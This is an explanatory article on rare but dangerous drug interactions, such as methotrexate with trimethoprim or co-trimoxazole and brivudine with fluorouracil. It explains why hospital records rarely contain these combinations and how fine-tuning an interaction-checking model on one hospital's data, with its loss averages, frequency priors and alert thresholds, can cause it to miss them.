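# Rare drug interactions and clinical AI models fine-tuned on one hospital's data

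## Drug interactions and the models that check for them

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or blood level of another drug taken with it. Most interactions do little harm, but a few can kill, so hospitals use software to check each new prescription against the drugs a patient already takes. Artificial intelligence models can now do some of this checking, and a hospital may adapt a general model to its patients by training it further on the hospital's own records. But some dangerous combinations hardly ever appear in those records, and a model that recognised one before the extra training may miss it afterwards.

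### Two kinds of interaction

Pharmacologists distinguish two kinds of drug interaction. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug alters how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes another, so the second drug's level in the blood rises or falls. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the levels may stay the same, but both drugs act on the same target or process in the body and their effects add up. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labelled 565,731 interacting pairs from the drug database DrugBank and found the two kinds about equally common, with roughly 52% pharmacokinetic. Its keyword method counted any interaction type that matched both descriptions as pharmacokinetic, so the split hides the pairs that belong to both kinds.

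Methotrexate treats cancer at high doses and, at up to 25 mg once a week, rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. Both methotrexate and trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, inhibit dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that cells need to make the active form of the vitamin folate. This shared effect is the pharmacodynamic part of their interaction. Cells without active folate cannot copy their DNA, which first affects fast-dividing cells, including the bone marrow cells that produce blood. According to bpacnz's *Medicines safety* (2026), a New Zealand prescribing guide, the combination raises the risk of bone marrow suppression, and the risk can last for weeks to months after the patient stops methotrexate.

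The pharmacokinetic half concerns the kidneys, which remove almost all of a methotrexate dose. Doctors often prescribe trimethoprim in a fixed combination with a second antibiotic, sulfamethoxazole, called co-trimoxazole (brand name Bactrim). Sulfamethoxazole competes for the transport proteins that carry methotrexate into the urine. It also displaces methotrexate from proteins in the blood, which leaves more of the drug free to act. Pathak (2025), in *Fatal Flaw in the Folate Pathway*, reports that kidney clearance of free methotrexate fell from 12.1 to 5.6 ml per kilogram per minute, the free share rose from 37.4% to 52.2%, and total exposure rose by 66% on average. Pathak cites a 1990 study of children with leukaemia and a later review for these figures, so they may not apply exactly to an adult on a weekly dose.

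Sources disagree about whether trimethoprim alone slows the elimination of methotrexate. *Interacting safely with low-dose methotrexate* (2024), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, lists co-trimoxazole under both pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic interactions, but trimethoprim alone only under pharmacodynamic ones. A French regional medicines body, OMEDIT Pays de la Loire (2022), names trimethoprim itself among the drugs that slow the elimination of methotrexate at doses above 20 mg a week. The disagreement matters little for building a checker, because Medsafe's *Interaction reminder* (2022) advises prescribers to avoid both products in patients on methotrexate whenever possible. Medsafe issued the reminder after a report of a death in a patient who had received trimethoprim. A checker does, however, have to recognise the danger under every name the antibiotic goes by.

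Pathak describes a 69-year-old woman who took 20 mg of methotrexate a week for arthritis and received a five-day course of co-trimoxazole for a skin infection. Ten days after finishing the course, she arrived in hospital short of breath, with a rash and a rapidly falling blood count. Her white cells fell to 410 per microlitre, against a normal minimum of 4,500, her mouth began to bleed, and she died on the fifth day. The methotrexate level in her blood was below the usual toxic threshold, which may have misled the doctors. The blood specialist did not mention methotrexate as a possible cause, and nobody gave the antidote, leucovorin. Her age, weak kidneys and lack of folate made her more vulnerable than most patients. Still, the easiest time to prevent the interaction was when somebody ordered the antibiotic.

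Most patients who take low-dose methotrexate with co-trimoxazole (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) do not die as a result. In *Co‐prescription of low‐dose methotrexate and trimethoprim‐sulfamethoxazole*, Sadeghi, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) followed 1,602 older adults in Ontario who took both drugs, and matched each with a similar patient who received a cephalosporin, another type of antibiotic, instead of co-trimoxazole. Within 30 days, 14 patients in the first group and 15 in the second had died. Hospital admissions were about 1.5 times as likely with co-trimoxazole. There were too few deaths to rule out a near doubling or a halving of the death rate. Still, a dataset of patients on both drugs will consist mostly of people who had no serious complications.

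Such patients are also rare. France's medicines regulator reviewed claims data on more than 600,000 people in ANSM's *Formation restreinte Interactions médicamenteuses* (2023). In those data, 40,639 people took co-trimoxazole between 2009 and 2018 and 4,758 took methotrexate at non-cancer doses, but only 209 took both at once. Ten of the 209 were hospitalised with a serious blood disorder, and five of those ten had leukaemia diagnoses suggesting that they were also on chemotherapy, which itself damages the marrow. The numbers were too small to estimate how much risk the combination adds.

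### Severity grades

Databases grade each interaction by severity. A widely used scale, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer's commercial product Lexi-Interact, runs from A to X. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives short definitions of the grades, and *Prevalence and factors associated with potential drug-drug interactions in prescriptions*, a pharmacy study from Uganda, describes the action recommended for each one.

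| Grade | Short definition | What the prescriber should do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No known interaction | Nothing |
| B | No action needed | Nothing; some evidence of an interaction, little or none of clinical concern |
| C | Monitor therapy | Continue both drugs, watch for harm, perhaps adjust a dose |
| D | Consider therapy modification | Weigh benefit against risk for this patient; change a dose, monitor closely or choose another drug |
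| X | Avoid combination | Do not give the two together |

*Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions*, an intensive-care study, classes interactions graded D or X as severe because both grades require a clinician to make an active decision, but it cautions that the two are not equally urgent. The study used the database's grades without having a clinician review them. "Severe" here describes an interaction's entry in a reference work, not whether a given patient came to harm.

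Reference works sometimes differ, and their ratings change. France uses its own scale, and its regulator, the ANSM, had rated methotrexate with co-trimoxazole "contraindicated", the top level, at every dose. Clinicians complained that some patients had no other suitable antibiotic, and in 2023 the ANSM committee voted to move the pair down one level, to "not recommended", for "medical" (non-cancer) doses of methotrexate. Advice to avoid a pair whenever possible, and otherwise to monitor the blood count, would fit either D or X on the American scale.

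### Three ways to check a prescription

The oldest kind of checker works from rules. When a doctor enters an order, the software pairs the new drug with every drug on the patient's list, looks up each pair in an interaction database, and displays an alert if the interaction's grade is high enough. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 21 for a patient on 7 drugs to 105 for a patient on 15. Rule-based software finds every interaction in its database, as Blotske and colleagues point out, provided that somebody queries it. A rare pair is as easy to look up as a common one. But the software cannot flag a pair that is missing from the database, and it can produce alerts that do not apply to the patient. *Clinical Pharmacology in Sarcoidosis*, a guide to treating that inflammatory disease, notes that some ordering systems flag methotrexate with common painkillers or stomach-acid drugs,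 although those interactions matter only at high methotrexate doses.

A second kind of checker is a statistical model that learns from hospital records. It takes a patient's history as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and estimates a probability, such as the probability that a pharmacist will change the order or that the patient will suffer a particular harm. Such a model can account for age, dose and kidney function, which a simple list of drug pairs cannot. But it learns about a combination from the patients in its records who took that combination.

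Large language models are the newest kind. They read text, so they can work from a medication list or from free-text notes, and may pick up that a patient gets weekly methotrexate from an outside clinic even though the hospital's own list omits it. To turn such a model into a checker, a developer can ask whether two drugs interact and compare the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to "Yes" and "No". Liang and colleagues score open models like this. The formula is

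P(Yes) = e^(score for Yes) / (e^(score for Yes) + e^(score for No)),

so that scores of 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" give a probability of 88%. The checker raises an alert whenever the probability exceeds a threshold that the developer has chosen. Language models so far find interactions unevenly, and less reliably than a database lookup.

### Adapting a general model to one hospital

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, when they run enormous amounts of text through the model, have it predict the next word or word fragment at each point, and adjust the weights after each prediction to make the correct one more probable. Drug leaflets and regulators' warnings are presumably part of that text, which would explain how a general model can flag the combination of methotrexate and trimethoprim without special training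 in pharmacology.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. In local fine-tuning, the dataset comes from one hospital or health system and might pair each past medication list with the pharmacist's decision about it. Each hospital has its own abbreviations, stock of drugs and mix of patients, so its data differ from the model's pretraining data, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. For example, a general model may misread "MTX Mon" in a nurse's note, and a few hundred local examples could well fix that. If the developer has published the weights, the hospital can also fine-tune the model on its own machines and keep patient records on site.

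There are two common ways to go about it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing power and produces a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. The weights sit in tables, and if W is a table with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

in its place, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 8. Only A and B change during training. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% of them. The hospital can also remove the add-on and have the general model back exactly as it was.

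LoRA keeps the model's original weights, but it may still change answers that draw on the model's old knowledge. While the add-on is active, the model uses the product BA in its calculation for every prescription, including those unlike anything in the hospital's data.

Neither method is harmful in itself. Liang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune open models that had been guessing almost at random about unfamiliar drugs, and the models became competitive with specialised methods. But half of the drug pairs in their training set interacted, whereas a hospital's records are mostly ordinary prescriptions and contain few examples of rare interactions.

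### Counting hits and misses

Three measures of a checker's performance are calculated from the same four counts. The numbers below are invented, for a model that has checked 10,000 medication lists, 50 of which contain a severe interaction.

| | Severe interaction | No severe interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

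Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of dangerous lists that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe lists that the model leaves alone, here 9,751 of 9,950, or 98%. Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of alerts that are right, here 40 of 239, or about 17%. Even with 98% specificity, a doctor using this model would see roughly five false alarms for every true one.

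Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common severe interactions are. If half of the 10,000 lists contained one, the value would be almost 98% at the same recall and specificity. Test sets for interaction checkers are often balanced like this. Blotske and colleagues, for example, matched every correct severity label in their two-drug test with an incorrect one. Precision measured on such a test set is a poor guide to how many false alarms a ward would get.

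Recall has a different weakness, which is that it may fall only slightly when a model stops catching a rare interaction. Suppose that two of the 50 dangerous lists contain methotrexate with trimethoprim, and that the model used to catch both but now misses both. Recall for that combination drops from 100% to zero, but overall recall drops only from 80% to 76%, a change that could easily pass for chance, and specificity stays the same.

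### From the record to the missed alert

For methotrexate and trimethoprim, the suspected failure would run through the following steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Prescribers know the warning, and pharmacists or existing alerts stop many of the orders that slip through. The hospital's records end up with a handful of patients on both drugs, or none.
2. The hospital takes a general model that flags the pair and fine-tunes it on those records.
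3. Training adjusts the model to fit the cases that are present. Few or no examples penalise it for treating this pair as safe, while thousands of uneventful antibiotic prescriptions reward the answer "no alert".
4. The model's score for "Yes" on the pair slips, say from 2 to −1 with "No" still at 0. The probability of an interaction falls from 88% to 27%, below an alert threshold of 50%.
5. The hospital tests the adapted model on other records from the same wards. The pair is missing there too, so recall and specificity look as good as before, or better.
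6. A doctor orders trimethoprim for a patient on weekly methotrexate, and no alert appears.

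## How dangerous drug combinations go missing from hospital records

A dangerous drug combination may be missing from a hospital's records because no patient there took it. It can also go missing because a pharmacist stopped the order, nobody connected the patient's illness with the drugs, the hospital does not stock one of them, or an analyst deleted the relevant rows when preparing the data. A combination that does reach the training data may still be labeled "safe". Researchers have measured some of these losses much better than others.

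### Few patients take the combination

Suppose, to take an invented example, that doctors order a certain dangerous pair of drugs in 1 of every 50,000 admissions, and that a hospital has the records of 30,000 admissions. The expected number of cases is 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.6. If the orders occur independently of one another, the chance that the records contain no case at all is

(1 − 1/50,000)^30,000 ≈ e^(−0.6) ≈ 55%.

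The chance of exactly one case is about 33%, and of two or more about 12%. One missing pair might not matter much, but interaction databases list many pairs. If 1,000 severe pairs are each as rare as this one, about 550 of them never appear in the hospital's records. Five times as many records would reduce that number to about 50, but the hospital might have to include records from years ago, when its doctors prescribed differently.

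Methotrexate with co-trimoxazole is a real pair of roughly this kind. Sadeghi and colleagues drew their 1,602 patients from 20 years of records for all of Ontario, about 80 patients a year. Matching may have excluded some patients, and the study did not cover younger adults. But even if the number were twice as high, most hospitals in the province would see only a case or two a year.

In *A dataset quantifying polypharmacy in the United States*, Quinn and Shah (2017) look more broadly at how thinly patients are spread over drug combinations. They used outpatient prescription claims from 2007 to 2014 for more than 100 million Americans with private or supplementary Medicare insurance. They divided each patient's history into 30-day windows and counted a patient as exposed to a drug if the supply overlapped with the window by even one day. They recorded the exact set of drugs in each window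 and found 220 million distinct sets. In about 10% of windows, the patient's set appeared nowhere else in the database. In a random sample of 100,000 patients, the figure was about 20%.

Quinn and Shah describe the 10% and 20% in one place as shares of combinations rather than of windows, but their other numbers fit windows better. They counted 5.1 billion exposures to single drugs, at an average of about 3.2 drugs per window, which makes roughly 1.6 billion windows. A tenth of those is 160 million, so most of the 220 million combinations would have occurred exactly once.

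The share of one-off sets also gives an idea of how often a new one will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, which bears the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next observation is of a kind nobody has seen before at

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, take one observation out of the data at random and treat it as if it were the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the rest of the data only if that kind occurred once, and N₁ of the N observations fit that description.

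Applied to the claims data, the formula suggests that about one in ten new windows would contain a set of drugs that appears nowhere in the records of more than 100 million people. For a database of 100,000 patients, closer to what a single health system might have, the share would be about one in five, so having a thousand times as many patients only roughly halves it.

The estimate assumes that observations are independent, but these are not. A patient who takes the same nine drugs for a year contributes about twelve identical windows, so that combination doesn't count as a one-off even if no other patient takes it. The chance that a new patient takes a combination missing from the records is therefore probably higher than 10%.

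A survey that counts each person once avoids this problem. *Co-Prescription Trends in a Large Cohort of Subjects Predict Substantial Drug-Drug Interactions* (Sutherland, Daly and colleagues, 2015) analysed a US survey in which interviewers asked 10,537 people to list their medicines and show the containers. Among adults taking three drugs, there were 98 different regimens for every 100 people, and among those taking five or more, no two had the same regimen. However, the survey's small sample makes regimens look more unusual than they are.

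A combination of drugs can be unique even if every pair in it is common. A patient on eight drugs, for example, is taking 28 different pairs, all of which may be common. Since most known interactions are between two drugs, the Good-Turing figures above overstate the problem for an interaction checker, perhaps by a lot. A better estimate would need the number of pairs that occur exactly once. Quinn and Shah's published files list every pair, but they show any count below 100 only as "<100" to protect patients' privacy.

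The limited evidence on pairs also points to large gaps. The survey that Sutherland and colleagues used covered 690 drugs, which can form 237,705 pairs. Only 672 of these pairs were used by at least 0.1% of the population and reported by five or more respondents. *Prevalence, predictors, and clinical relevance of drug–drug interactions in outpatient prescribing* (Aarabi, Semnani and colleagues, 2026) checked nearly 2.4 million prescriptions from Tehran against Micromedex, a commercial interaction database. It found 4,725 different interacting pairs, out of what it counts as 16,529 possible ones. If 16,529 is the total that Micromedex lists for the drugs the study looked up, more than two thirds of the known interactions did not occur on any prescription in eleven months, even though those drugs were the 100 that doctors prescribed most.

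### Warnings stop the order

Rarity makes both harmless and dangerous drug pairs less likely to appear in a hospital's records, but prevention removes the dangerous ones in particular. Doctors avoid combinations they know to be deadly, and alerts and pharmacists catch some of the orders that doctors place anyway. If alerts and pharmacists stop nine out of ten orders for the invented pair above, the expected number of cases falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and the chance that the records contain no cases rises from 55% to 94%.

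The orders that do go through are probably not typical either. A doctor who knowingly gives co-trimoxazole to a patient on methotrexate, because no other antibiotic is suitable, may lower a dose or check the patient's blood every few days. These patients should do better than those whose doctor overlooked the interaction. A model trained on these closely managed cases would then underestimate the danger of the combination when doctors take no precautions.

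The hospital's choice of which records to export affects how many of the dangerous orders that pharmacists stopped appear in the training data. A list of the drugs that nurses gave omits these orders. A model that checks prescriptions needs them as examples, and the hospital can include them by exporting the orders along with the pharmacist's decision on each.

The clearest sign that warnings reduce the number of cases comes from reports of harm sent to regulators about brivudine, a shingles treatment. The body turns brivudine into a substance that permanently disables DPD, the enzyme that breaks down the cancer drug fluorouracil and its relatives, such as capecitabine. The cancer drug then builds up to toxic levels. According to the European Medicines Agency's French-language safety review, *Conclusions scientifiques et motifs de la modification des termes*, the manufacturer had received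 52 reports of this interaction by July 2019, all but one of them serious. Over the same period, patients took 58.1 million daily doses of brivudine, or about 8 million seven-day courses.

Between August and October 2012, doctors received a letter warning them about the interaction. Counted by the date patients fell ill, there were 9.7 reported cases per million patients in the year to June 2013 and none in the following year. The rate then returned to between about 4 and 9 per million. The peak year seems to have had only about five cases, but chance would not usually produce a fall from five to none. The letter either changed what doctors prescribed for a while or changed what they reported.

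Prevention is far from complete, however. Sánchez-Valle, Correia and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence and differences in the co-administration of drugs known to interact*, cite earlier research in which doctors overrode 55% to 98% of interaction alerts. They also tested whether prescribers avoid interactions at all, using electronic records from Blumenau in Brazil, Catalonia in Spain and Indianapolis in the United States. For comparison, they simulated patients who received as many drugs as real patients in the same age group, but chose the drugs at random from those used by that age group. If doctors avoid interactions, real patients should have fewer of them than simulated ones.

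Real patients had fewer interactions than simulated ones at younger ages, but more above the age of 20 in Catalonia and above 40 in Blumenau and Indianapolis. Sánchez-Valle and colleagues suspect that this is because illnesses that often occur together call for drugs that interact. The higher numbers are good evidence against the idea that prescribers generally filter out interactions. They don't settle whether prescribers filter out the few deadliest pairs, because most of the interactions in all three places were moderate.

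Even pairs rated most severe are not always rare in the records. In the Tehran data, 4.7% of prescriptions contained a pair that Micromedex classes as contraindicated, its highest grade. Most of these paired ketorolac with another anti-inflammatory painkiller, such as naproxen. The number of orders that prevention removes probably depends on how well known the danger is and on whether anyone checks the order, so the effect at one hospital is hard to estimate without its log of alerts and cancelled orders.

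### Nobody records the harm

A model that learns from patient outcomes needs cases in which a dangerous pair did harm, and these are far rarer than exposures to the pair. If 1 exposure in 20 causes harm, the invented hospital can expect 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.03 harmed patients per pair. Across all 1,000 pairs that is 30 patients, and about 970 of the pairs have no harmed patient. The rate of 1 in 20 is close to the one in the French claims data on methotrexate with co-trimoxazole, although chemotherapy may explain half of the cases there.

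Somebody then has to connect the illness to the drug combination and write it down. The blood specialist in Pathak's fatal case did not, and codes based on that specialist's notes might record bone marrow failure without naming any drug. A patient who falls ill days after the last antibiotic tablet, as that one did, could also easily end up in a different hospital from the one that ordered the antibiotic, and the first hospital would have a record of an uneventful course of treatment. Sadeghi and colleagues could follow their patients for 30 days only because they had linked health records for the whole province.

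Most research on unrecorded harm concerns reports to medicines regulators. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, so regulators typically heard about 6 of every 100 adverse reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* appears to cite the same review but gives 94% as the upper end of the range. 94% is more plausible as the median, because the same passage also mentions rates above 95%. The passage describes little difference between hospitals and community practice. At a 6% reporting rate, the 30 harmed patients in the invented hospital would lead to about two reports.

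Doctors also fail to report very severe reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition, usually a reaction to a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. But reporting rates differ widely between places. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs and 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis from drugs other than antimicrobials.

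None of these percentages applies directly to a training set. A reaction that nobody reports to the regulator may still appear in the patient's notes or diagnosis codes, so the share of harm missing from hospital records could be well below 94%. Under-reporting can also delay an interaction's entry into the database, because regulators and database editors rely partly on these reports to discover interactions.

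### The drug is not in use locally

Brivudine is also a drug that many hospitals may never use. *Advances and Perspectives in the Management of Varicella-Zoster Virus Infections* describes it as licensed for shingles in several European countries. In Germany, where it is sold, the medicines regulator BfArM warns in its *Direct Healthcare Professional Communication (DHPC) on brivudine* that the drug's interaction with fluorouracil and related drugs can be fatal, and that patients must wait at least four weeks after finishing brivudine before starting any of them.

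A hospital in a country without brivudine may treat thousands of cancer patients with fluorouracil and never record the two drugs together. If it fine-tunes a model on those records, none of the fluorouracil examples will include brivudine. This gap can cause harm only once a patient arrives with brivudine from abroad or the drug goes on sale locally. Doctors there are likely to be unfamiliar with the interaction, so an interaction checker would be especially useful.

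Sánchez-Valle and colleagues quantify how much the drugs in use can differ between places. Omeprazole, in the last row of the table, reduces stomach acid, and clonazepam is a sedative that also treats epilepsy. The two interact, but the interaction is usually not life-threatening.

| | Blumenau | Catalonia | Indianapolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 133,047 | 5,555,924 | 264,607 |
| Different drugs | 140 | 814 | 1,228 |
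| Pairs those drugs can form | 9,730 | 330,891 | 753,378 |
| Patients given omeprazole with clonazepam | 5,076 (3.8%) | 47,811 (0.9%) | 256 (0.1%) |

Only 106 drugs and 149 known interacting pairs appeared in all three places. Part of the difference comes from the data rather than medical practice. The Blumenau records cover only what the public system dispensed over 18 months, and patients there can also buy drugs privately. The Indianapolis records include drugs given in hospital, and the Catalan records cover eleven years.

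A purchasing decision can make a drug interaction common in one place and rare in another. Blumenau's public system supplied omeprazole but no other drug in its class, so patients on clonazepam who needed one got omeprazole, which interacts with clonazepam. Doctors in Indianapolis could choose, and they mostly prescribed an alternative that does not interact with it. The combination of omeprazole and clonazepam was almost 40 times as common in Blumenau as in Indianapolis. A hospital therefore cannot tell from national statistics which interactions its own records lack.

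A hospital's mix of patients also leaves gaps in its records, even when the hospital has done nothing wrong. A children's hospital will have few elderly patients taking weekly methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and a hospital without a cancer ward will rarely give fluorouracil.

### Data preparation deletes rare items

Some combinations are recorded but later removed when an analyst cleans the data. Aarabi and colleagues started with 3,093,481 prescriptions from Tehran and dropped 563,119 (18%) because they contained none of the 100 most prescribed drugs. This cutoff is sensible for measuring how common interactions are in everyday practice, since somebody had to look up each drug in Micromedex and clean the results by hand. But if training data for an interaction checker were prepared this way, a pair of drugs outside the top 100 would remain only if the same prescription also included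 a top-100 drug.

The study also left out 128,638 prescriptions that each listed only one drug, since one drug cannot interact with itself. But a patient may get methotrexate from a rheumatologist and, months later, a separate prescription for trimethoprim alone from a family doctor. An analyst can find that interaction only by linking the two prescriptions and working out whether the patient was taking both drugs at the same time.

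Linking by date can miss a dangerous combination when one drug's effect outlasts its use. For Blumenau and Indianapolis, Sánchez-Valle and colleagues counted two drugs as taken together if the periods of use overlapped by at least one day. In healthy adults, the DPD enzyme needs 18 days after the last dose of brivudine to recover fully. A patient who finishes brivudine and starts capecitabine ten days later is therefore in serious danger, but the overlap rule would not count the two drugs as taken together.

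Another common filter removes creams and drops, on the assumption that little of the drug reaches the rest of the body. Aarabi and colleagues excluded prescriptions if the drug's name included words such as "cream", "lotion" and "drops". Sánchez-Valle and colleagues removed topical drugs and, in two of the three places, eye medicines. This is reasonable for most interactions, but EMA's ban on combining brivudine with fluorouracil explicitly covers fluorouracil applied to the skin.

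Rare drug names also go missing. When preparing the Blumenau data, Sánchez-Valle and colleagues translated the Portuguese drug names into English and discarded any substance they could not match to a DrugBank entry. Other researchers look only for common pairs from the start. Tragni, Casula and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence of the Prescription of Potentially Interacting Drugs*, studied prescriptions for almost 2.1 million people in two Italian regions but looked for only 27 pairs, which they chose partly by how much Italians used the drugs.

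Developers of statistical models have a technical reason to filter too. A model that takes codes as input needs a fixed list of them. Developers often drop codes that appear fewer than some minimum number of times, or merge them into a single code for "other", because the model cannot learn much from two or three examples. The model then cannot distinguish a patient on brivudine from a patient on any other rare drug. Language models do not need such a list, but they cannot learn from a prescription that the developer deleted before fine-tuning. Datasets built from reference works rather than patient records are also filtered. ColdDDI, for example, filtered the pairs it took from DrugBank.

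### Unrecorded pairs become "safe" examples

To train a checker, developers need examples of both safe and dangerous prescriptions. Hardly anyone tests a pair of drugs to prove it harmless, so developers usually treat every pair without a recorded problem as safe. This "safe" group mixes harmless pairs with pairs that nobody has studied and pairs whose harm nobody recorded. ColdDDI's non-interacting pairs are also unverified.

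The number of wrong labels depends on where the labels come from. An interaction database labels methotrexate with trimethoprim correctly whether or not the patient came to harm, but it mislabels any interaction it does not yet list. Sánchez-Valle and colleagues used the 2011 version of DrugBank to apply one standard to all their records, although their data ran until 2018. Any interaction that DrugBank added after 2011 therefore counted as no interaction. They took their severity grades from Drugs.com, a website for an American audience, and point out that it may not cover drugs used elsewhere. A hospital that used a list made in another country would risk mislabelling drugs that are uncommon in that country.

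The pharmacist's decision is closer to what happens on the ward, but using it as a label introduces different errors. If a doctor overrides an alert and the pharmacist lets the order stand, the prescription is recorded as needing no change. Sometimes that is correct, because the doctor had a good reason and arranged extra blood tests. But the prescription gets the same label if the doctor dismissed the alert without reading it. With override rates of 55% or more, these two kinds of orders together could easily outnumber those that somebody changed.

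Labels based on what happened to the patient are the least reliable for rare interactions. The 1,000 pairs in the invented hospital together produce about 600 exposures if nobody stops an order. At a harm rate of 1 in 20, about 30 of those patients are harmed. Even if the hospital coded every injury perfectly, 95% of its examples of dangerous pairs would be labeled "safe". If it failed to connect half of the injuries with the drugs, the share would be 97.5%.

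## How training on few examples leads to missed cases

A model may learn very little even from a correctly labelled example of a dangerous drug pair. Training lowers the model's average error, and a handful of prescriptions hardly affects an average over a hundred thousand. If the few examples also resemble one another, the model may learn the wrong thing from them.

### Rare cases barely change the average

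The usual measure of error on one training example is the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Its unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. If the examples fall into groups, such as prescriptions that contain the same pair of drugs, then

average loss = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + … + fₙLₙ,

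where f is a group's share of all examples and L is the average loss within that group.

Suppose a dangerous drug pair makes up 1 in 100,000 training examples. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats on that pair, and a model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.605 nats. The second model is useless for this pair, but its average loss is only 0.000045 nats higher (4.5/100,000). Raising its probability for the right answer on all other examples from 0.90000 to 0.90004 would offset the difference.

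Developers often stop training once the average loss no longer improves noticeably. In *EHRAdapt*, a study of rare events in patient records, Goncalves, Liu and Ray (2026) counted a change as an improvement only if it was at least 0.005 nats, which is more than 100 times the dangerous drug pair's effect on the average loss.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of how language models handle rare facts, describes the expected adjustment to a model's weights from a fact as proportional to how often the fact appears in the training data. Later adjustments from common data can then overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact.

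Real models use the same weights for every prescription, so training tends to make changes that slightly improve the predictions for thousands of ordinary antibiotic orders even if they ruin the prediction for one dangerous drug pair. The pair's small share of the data does not cause this error by itself. A model with unlimited capacity, data and training time would learn the rare pairs too, because the average loss is lowest when the loss in every group is as low as possible.

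### How frequency enters the logit

A model also learns how common each answer is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a prescription is proportional to the probability of that prescription given the answer, times the overall frequency of the answer. Taking logarithms gives the logit that an ideal model would produce:

logit = ln P(prescription | answer) + ln P(answer) + a constant.

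The constant is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared. In the invented set of 10,000 medication lists from earlier, 50 contained a severe interaction, so the frequency term puts "alert" 5.3 points below "no alert" (ln(50/9,950) ≈ −5.3). For the probability of "alert" to reach 50%, the details of a list must be 199 times as typical of dangerous lists as of safe ones.

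Goncalves and colleagues built the frequency term into their model, which predicts the next event in a patient's record. Before training, they gave each possible event a starting score equal to the logarithm of its share of events in the training data. This alone cut the loss from 11.27 to 6.37 nats before the model had processed any patient's history, which is like narrowing a choice from 78,388 equally likely events to about 585. An event that appeared once in the training data started 18.3 points below the most common event, which appeared 87.6 million times.

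Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, propose subtracting the frequency term from each logit. The model then picks the answer under which the prescription is most likely, however rare that answer is. This rule minimises balanced error, which averages the error rates for each answer so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Measured by ordinary error, by contrast, a checker that never raised an alert would get about 99.5% of the invented lists right.

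The frequency term is correct if new patients have the same mix of safe and dangerous prescriptions as the training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a correction for a different mix, which amounts to multiplying the model's odds of danger by the ratio of the overall odds among new patients to those in the training data. Suppose pharmacists stop nine out of ten dangerous orders before they reach the records. Dangerous orders are then about ten times as common among incoming orders as in the training data, and a prediction of 5% should be about 34%. The correction assumes that the dangerous orders in the records resemble the ones pharmacists stopped, which is doubtful if doctors manage the recorded cases unusually closely.

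### When a 2% chance should trigger an alert

A checker with perfectly accurate probabilities will still miss dangerous prescriptions if it reports only the most likely answer. Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which may mean acting as if a less likely answer were true. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

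Let p be the probability of a severe interaction. Staying silent has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The alert is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, the checker should raise an alert whenever the probability of a severe interaction is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. At a probability of 2%, the expected harm is 0.02 × 200 = 4 units for staying silent and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 units for raising an alert, so the checker should raise the alert. A checker that reports the most likely answer uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally harmful.

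Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different starting points. A correct alert also takes a doctor's time. If every alert costs one unit, whether or not it is right, the threshold becomes 1/200 instead of 1/201, which makes no practical difference here. The cost of a miss is much harder to settle. An alert right at the threshold has 200 chances in 201 of being false, and doctors who already override most alerts may start to ignore the rest. The cost of one more false alarm therefore probably rises with the number of alerts, so a hospital cannot set the ratio just once.

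How a language model produces its answer also affects whether it reports a rare interaction. Many systems discard the least likely words before choosing the next one, and Badhe and colleagues point out that the correct answer to a question about a rare fact is often among the discarded words. A checker that writes out its answer might never mention an interaction to which it gives a 2% probability. A developer who instead reads the logits for "Yes" and "No" directly can choose any threshold for flagging the interaction.

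A low threshold also leaves some room for error. With a threshold of 1/201, the checker in the earlier example would still flag methotrexate with trimethoprim after the probability of "Yes" fell from 88% to 27%. The score for "Yes" would have to fall 5.3 points below the score for "No" before the alert disappeared.

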